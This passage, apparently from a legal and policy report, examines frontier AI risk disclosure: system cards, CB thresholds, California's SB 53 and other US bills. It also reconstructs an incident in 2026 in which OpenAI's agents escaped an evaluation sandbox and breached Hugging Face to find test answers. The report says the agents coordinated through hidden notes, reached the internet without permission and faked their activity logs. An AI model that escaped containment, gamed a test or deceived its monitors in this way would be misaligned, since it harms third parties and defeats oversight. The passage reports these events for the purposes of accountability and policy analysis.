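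More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still had not settled whether its models passed the lower threshold, CB-1. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes, and that it was treating its recent models as if they did. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic continued this practice and also applied the expanded biological safeguards it had put on some earlier models.

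This kind of caution weakens the incentive to find out how dangerous a model is. The Mythos 5.1 card says that Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is a reasonable use of scarce experts, but a buyer who reads "treated as CB-1" on successive cards cannot tell whether the danger is growing.

Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. It found that Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged technical matters, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and had several of the same weaknesses.

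The evidence came largely from small groups of people. Experts developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None gave it a 4. The three chemists disagreed so widely that a fourth could have changed the overall assessment considerably.

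Another exercise is harder to reconcile with a clear "no". Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, the firm that ran the exercise, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. However, the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed, and knowing plant disease well is far from having world-leading expertise in weapons.

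Anthropic was fairly open about other limits. The model without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a few tasks. Anthropic also planned to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because designs that score well might not work biologically. The testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others kept relying on them. This matters for CB-2, because a well-resourced team would probably include people who know how to challenge the model.

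### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, agrees that the model does not reach CB-2 but asks what higher score would have changed the decision. He quotes Anthropic's results from a 16-hour exercise with one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for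 feasibility. Without a rule for weighing the longer time estimate against the low feasibility scores, a reader cannot say how close the model came to the threshold.

Mowshowitz expects that some later model will make a sudden leap, or that someone will find a way around the weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The worry is reasonable, because gradual improvement can look sudden when only complete success counts, as it did when the arithmetic of GPT-3 models was scored all-or-nothing. If a project succeeds only when ten independent decisions are all correct, raising a model's accuracy on each from 70% to 90% raises its success rate from 3% to 35%. Scoring each decision separately would give earlier warning if the testers had identified the right decisions.

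Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its misalignment analysis, so the company accepts the general point. Mowshowitz had already made his complaint about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he supported the release but thought that Anthropic's assessment process was breaking down. He has repeatedly accepted the company's decisions while doubting that its method will keep producing good ones. Correct decisions about models well below a threshold are weak evidence that the company will decide correctly about the first model to cross it.

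OpenAI has handled the lower threshold in much the same way. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway, as a precaution. The two companies differ more in how much they publish. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's very long ones.

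### What a useful statement of ignorance contains

To learn something about a particular model, a reader needs more than an admission that tests are imperfect. The reader needs to know what the developer tested, how hard it tried, what it left out, what result would have changed its decision, and how confident it is. The card for Claude Opus 4 contains much of this:

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4 |
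|---|---|
| What the developer tested | Planning to acquire a biological weapon, virology tasks, and conversations with biosecurity experts |
| How hard it tried | Groups of 8 to 10 people for up to two days, a model without safeguards, and three days of expert questioning |
| What it left out | Its own tests on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it left to government partners |
| What result would have changed the decision | Ratios of 2.8 and 5 in the planning trial, though Anthropic did not follow the first mechanically |
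| How confident it was | Confident that the model was below ASL-4, unable to say so for ASL-3 |

Two proposals from 2025 would make such information routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, under which developers would explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they drew out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation, including who carried it out, what access the evaluators had and who reviewed their work. STREAM would help readers judge the 63% score, and an audit card would help them decide how far to trust the people who reported it.

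Consider a sentence that could appear on almost any card: "Our tests found no conclusive evidence of dangerous biological capability, although all testing has limits." With the figures for Opus 4, it could become:

> People who used the model without safeguards scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, against 25% for people with only the internet. Each group had 8 to 10 members and up to two days. The trial did not include laboratory work. A score of 70% would have put the model at our limit, and we think there is about a one-in-three chance that a larger trial would put it there.

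The one-in-three chance is invented for illustration, and the other facts come from Anthropic's card. Unlike the original sentence, which nobody could check against anything, the longer version lets a critic object that the groups were too small, ask for a laboratory trial, or later compare the forecast with a larger study.

Anthropic also disclosed the limits it set in one test of Mythos 5.1. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens to complete an RNA design task that 57 people had also attempted. Because Anthropic disclosed the token limit as well as the score, outsiders can ask whether the model would have scored higher with more tokens.

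Some details are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld certain thresholds and results for Opus 4 but gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. A developer that withholds details can still tell the public that it has done so and who has seen them.

### When the seller writes the card

A system card is also part of a product launch, and the company that writes it chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, decides whether the model has passed, and can change the thresholds later. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a reader comparing cards from different months has to check that "below the threshold" means the same thing in each.

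A risk can be as easy to miss in a long system card as in a short one. If an important doubt appears on page 94, between a routine benchmark and general caveats, few customers will read it, but the developer can later point to it. Readers also stop noticing a warning that is repeated unchanged for every model.

Outside testing partly addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, among the outside groups that tested the model before release. METR (2026) is unusually clear about its terms. It worked without pay and had access to the model for 10 business days, half the minimum that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most risks. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

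METR evaluated Opus 5.5 on five AI research tasks. It did not check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. A customer who read only that METR had tested Opus 5.5 might wrongly assume that METR had looked for biological dangers. An audit card would list the evaluation's scope, METR's access and Anthropic's right to edit in fixed places, so readers could easily notice if another company's card left them out.

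A fixed disclosure format mainly makes omissions easier to see. It doesn't improve weak tests, and companies can learn to fill in a form without revealing much. To check whether the answers are true, someone independent has to repeat some of the tests and have the right to publish the results without the seller's approval.

### Models at work inside the company

A system card usually comes out with a product, which can be long after the model has begun doing important work for its developer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss models that carry out "privileged" tasks, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. They include models that the public can also use, because the danger comes from the work and the access it requires. A faulty model doing such work could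 corrupt safety research or its successor's training data before any customer had used it.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards apply, and who is in charge. Some of their questions have numerical answers, such as what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the models typically work without human direction for minutes, hours or days. A developer can answer both without knowing how its model will fail, and the answers show how far a failure could spread before anyone noticed.

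The main objection is that the answers could help competitors, thieves or a misaligned model trying to evade its monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting benchmark results for each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that developers may still withhold information because they fear what a regulator will think of their practices.

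Outsiders with access to a developer's systems can find faults that a questionnaire would miss. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Telling governments first

Publishing a newly found dangerous ability of an AI system can help attackers before anyone has prepared a defence. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) borrow a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately before publishing. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for the threatened systems,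 so they can respond before the news is public.

The proposal depends on companies knowing what to report. Many experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might keep quiet because they fear a report wouldn't be legally protected. Early warning also helps only after somebody has found a dangerous capability, so it can complement a duty to search but not replace it.

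While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then told the public on 5 December 2026 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, without naming the algorithms or describing their methods.

The statement still included useful information. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027. An organisation that relies on older cryptography could therefore tell which standards to adopt, but not how urgently its own systems needed them.

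The public could not check the claim because the method was withheld, but a government could. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation gave the public a reason to believe the warning without relying on the companies' word.

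## California's SB 53 and duties tied to what a developer has discovered

Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing system cards before any American law required them to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, made part of this practice compulsory. Developers must disclose the risks they have assessed, keep the safety promises they have published and report the incidents they discover, but the Act sets no minimum amount of testing.

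### Who must publish what

As enacted, SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

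| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review it yearly, and publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
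| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large frontier developers | In the same report |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents to the same office | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

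The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, and how it identifies and responds to incidents. A system card can serve as the transparency report. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the removals and keeps the full version for five years.

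The duty to report on internal use partly addresses Charnock and colleagues' concern about internal models. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. As in the EU, most ordinary faults fall outside the definition.

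The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the parameters that training sets), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

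Deception is the only category that does not require harm. Its exception for tests is sensible because a company can look for deception without having to report every instance it finds.

### What happens if a developer never looked

The word "foreseeable" in SB 53, as in the EU's AI Act, brings in constructive knowledge, but the California law does not define the word or say how much testing a developer must do before calling a danger unforeseeable. A company that never tested for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control could hardly call those dangers unforeseeable, since SB 53 names them. It would have a better argument that an unfamiliar route to harm was unforeseeable.

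The word "foreseeable" also affects incident reports. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable by definition, so a developer whose model killed 60 people in a way nobody had imagined could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. A court might well reject this reading, because it would excuse developers from reporting the most surprising disasters. Even under this reading, developers would have to report some of those disasters as a loss of control that causes death.

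The 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, which requires actual knowledge, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. If the period ran from the incident itself, such a company could miss the deadline before learning that the incident had happened.

The Act partly makes up for this. A large developer must describe how it identifies incidents and follow that description. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and a company would struggle to deny discovering something that an outsider had told it about. But a frontier developer with revenues of $500 million or less does not need a framework, so the Act does not require it to look for incidents, whereas the EU's code requires every signatory to do so.

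The Act also requires less than the EU's code when a developer discovers more after its first report. The developer "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

Finally, a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Ignorance helps a company show good faith, which depends on what it honestly believed, but may not help it show reasonableness, which depends on whether it had grounds for that belief. A company that never tested for an ability might sincerely announce that its model lacks it, but would have trouble showing that the announcement was reasonable. If it instead wrote "we did not test for this", the ban would not apply because the statement would be true.

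### What the bill lost in 2025

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 drew on their report.

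The new bill shrank too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns:

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Version before the committee |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Certain kinds of incident counted even without harm | Those kinds count only if harm results |
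| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries for the state |
| A ban on false or misleading statements | The same ban, with the exception for good faith and reasonableness |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A large coalition, including Anthropic, still supported the bill.

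The loss of audits matters most for undiscovered faults, because an auditor might have noticed that a company's tests were too weak to find anything. The narrower definition of an incident excludes many near misses. For example, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3%.

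### A dangerous ability found six months after release

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model on 1 March with a system card stating that the model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons. On 1 September, an outside researcher with better prompts and tools shows that it can, though nobody has been hurt.

| Date | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company releases the model | A transparency report, with summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
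| 1 September | The researcher tells the company about the ability | No incident report, but the company must do whatever its framework promises in such a case |
| 20 September | The company releases a substantially modified version with stronger safeguards | A new transparency report by that date |
| 1 November | The company learns that, three weeks earlier, attackers used the original model to make a weapon that seriously injured 60 people | An incident report by 16 November, or a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

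The gap on 1 September is surprising because the legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But the definition it adopted leaves out a capability that has not yet harmed anyone, unless the model has also deceived its developer. American law more generally has the same gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to publish alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers, effect on investors or industry-specific rule.

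If the Attorney General sued over the March card, the first question would be whether the card was false. The researcher did not change the model, so the model probably had the ability all along, and the card was wrong to say "cannot". "Our tests found no such ability" would have been true, though it could still mislead readers if the tests were very weak.

The company would then rely on the exception. The Act does not assign the burden of proving good faith and reasonableness, but courts often put it on the party that benefits from an exception. To prove good faith, the company would want records showing that nobody there had seen the ability before release. It would also want to show that it acted reasonably by documenting what it tested, how it elicited the model's abilities and why it thought that was enough. If it had tried only ordinary prompts, the Attorney General could cite the experiments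 on password-locked models to argue that its testing was inadequate.

The Act does not expressly require the company to correct the card after 1 September. Leaving the card online may or may not count as making a statement, but if the company repeated the claim to a customer on 2 September, it could no longer plead good faith. The company may also have further duties under its own framework, depending on what the framework promises. If it promises to reassess the model whenever serious new evidence appears, failing to do so would violate the Act.

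### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The best-known dispute over the Act so far centres on this dependence on a company's own promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its framework under the Act in May, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of these.

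OpenAI mentioned no such tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had evaluated both models, but under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project includes no assessment of loss of control. The allegation is therefore that required assessments were missing from what OpenAI published, not that it released untested models.

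OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it did but didn't publish them, it seems to have left out results that the Act requires it to summarise. Its best reply is probably that the Preparedness evaluations were the same assessments under another name. That could work for cyberattacks, where OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level, "critical", but it is much harder to accept for loss of control if no published evaluation covered it. An outsider could raise this dispute without access to the models, because it is about whether two documents match.

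In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded in February that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

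The Midas Project objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards they are graded against. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The Act therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep a framework vague. A promise to run a particular test helps the public, but it also gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce.

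### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the state legislature passed was stronger. According to FPF, it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban could have held developers responsible for the danger a model posed, even if they had kept their published commitments. The 72-hour deadline speeds up reporting of the incidents it covers, but does not by itself make companies look harder for faults.

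Illinois has gone further than California in requiring outside checks on developers. Its SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits find will depend on their scope. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework would catch missing risk tiers, but not a dangerous ability that the framework didn't require testing for.

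Congress has not passed a comparable law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The main federal proposals on reporting and approval differ in who would test the models:

| Bill | What it would require | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovery | The bill concerns reporting |
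| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Compliance with government safety standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company |

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would come closest to filling the gap in the hypothetical case. It would make dangerous capabilities themselves reportable to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). If the bill covered the model, the developer would have to report the ability by 8 September, before anyone had used it. But the bill's seven-day deadline, like California's 15-day deadline, would run from discovery.

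*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the other three bills would have a Commerce Department regulator oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a marked change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

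Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Before a company used a model internally, the act's evaluators could find faults that the company had missed. However, most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. The White House's SI Force is moving faster on outside checks and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

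### Trust, verification and the missing standard

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the fullest defence of laws like SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues write that rules made too early may lock in bad policy because AI changes so quickly, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Several contributors to the paper have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

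The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The multiple-choice virology test in Anthropic's Opus 4 card is good evidence for this view, because a statute prescribing that test would have required developers to keep running it after it had stopped being informative.

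SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews what companies send it, but the Act gives it no power to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. According to Fortune (2026), even OpenAI asked the state in August to go beyond reporting rules, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

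More fundamentally, critics think the Act lacks standards that developers must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports also called for mandatory, independent audits.

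The Carnegie argument is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it does not rule out a standard of effort that rises as methods improve, such as the EU's. Under SB 53, a developer that ran one quick test and one that spent months on elicitation could both publish the sentence "we found no dangerous capability", and the Act does not expressly require either to say how thoroughly it tested.

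California has begun to add more checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one state law that creates a voluntary scheme of accredited auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside AI companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the Assure Act would do what its title describes and extend the state's rules to model development. With enough access, these auditors could see a capability emerge during training, months before SB 53 requires a transparency report.

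## The Hugging Face breach: warnings, discovery and disclosure

The first major test of California's reporting rules came in July 2026, during an evaluation at OpenAI. While the company was measuring how well its models could hack, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

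### Who knew what, and when

A team at OpenAI saw the first warning signs more than six weeks before the breach. The company's report makes it possible to follow what different people knew:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents looked for ways around their restrictions and began leaving notes for one another on a shared server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
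| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team, which saw this and the notes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, called ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and an investigation found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | Incident responders, but their leaders did not know of the notes or see why they mattered |
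| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | Staff who wanted to know whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A second monitoring alert led back to ExploitGym | Security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Responders, who told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved |
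| 21 July | OpenAI made a public statement | Everyone |

The staff who responded on 27 June already had most of the important facts. They had traced the alert to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the server to exchange notes and reach other parts of the network. But they let the test continue, possibly because the models' task was to hack, so a successful run would include some hacking.

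After the 5 July finding, OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and reported a flaw to the maker of the server software on 6 July. It resumed hacking tests the next day. OpenAI followed the custom for reporting software flaws, but there was no similar custom of telling anyone that AI agents had exploited one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days after the breach ended. By then, the company had contained the intrusion and informed the police. It reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but said it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected and did not know which model the attacker had used. Although the account was incomplete, readers could act on its advice to replace their access tokens.

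OpenAI linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could easily have identified the source from its own records alone.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but did not mention the signs in May, the decision of 27 June or the compromise found on 5 July. It included those in a later technical report, where it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

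The technical report also estimates that OpenAI's current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had already reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach, so a rule about what to do with an alert would have helped more than better detection.

### Whether a company knows what one team has seen

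California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and the deadlines in the EU's code of practice run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Both depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Under this approach, OpenAI knew by about 26 May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, because one team had seen it. Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, accepting that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Courts are more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge when a claim requires an intent to deceive.

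It is fair to object to counting everything that anyone at a company has seen as something the company knows. A large company's monitoring tools produce many alerts, most of them harmless, so the company could "know" of thousands of events that nobody there has understood. OpenAI's leaders could say that they received a report of a compromised server, a familiar kind of problem, and not of agents co-operating to get around their restrictions.

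But if only the leaders' knowledge counted, a company would benefit from keeping bad news from them. A better rule would count what incident responders knew and what they would have learned from a reasonable follow-up. This adds a little constructive knowledge to a standard of actual knowledge. For 27 June, the question would be whether a careful responder who had seen agents exchanging notes would have read them and told someone senior.

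OpenAI has since adopted internal rules that come close to this. It is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised co-ordination between agents. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

No outsider has fully checked OpenAI's account of who knew what. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local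 that "what OpenAI knew and when" remains an open question.

### Below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why this is a plausible reading. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and the breach would have to meet three conditions:

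- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, since ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking within a closed environment.
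- It did so in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

The evidence on the first condition became stronger after the hearing. Mission Local reported that METR had found the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which is much better evidence of deception than breaking the rules of a test. On the third condition, a regulator could quote OpenAI's own description of the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI could answer that powerful hacking abilities increase the risk whether or not a model deceives anyone, and that the law is about the deception.

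KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the second condition differently, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit deception. If a company tests for one behaviour and discovers another, the state would presumably want to know.

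Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer must establish facts about deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report, although reports are supposed to help establish those facts. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until 20 July. A company that investigated less would have had even less reason to think the law applied. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary.

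State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the breach. New York's and Illinois's laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident as SB 53. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no known breakout has clearly met that definition.

### The dispute over "serious incident" in the EU

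OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the definition, an incident or malfunction of an AI system must "directly or indirectly" lead to at least one of four things:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
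- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

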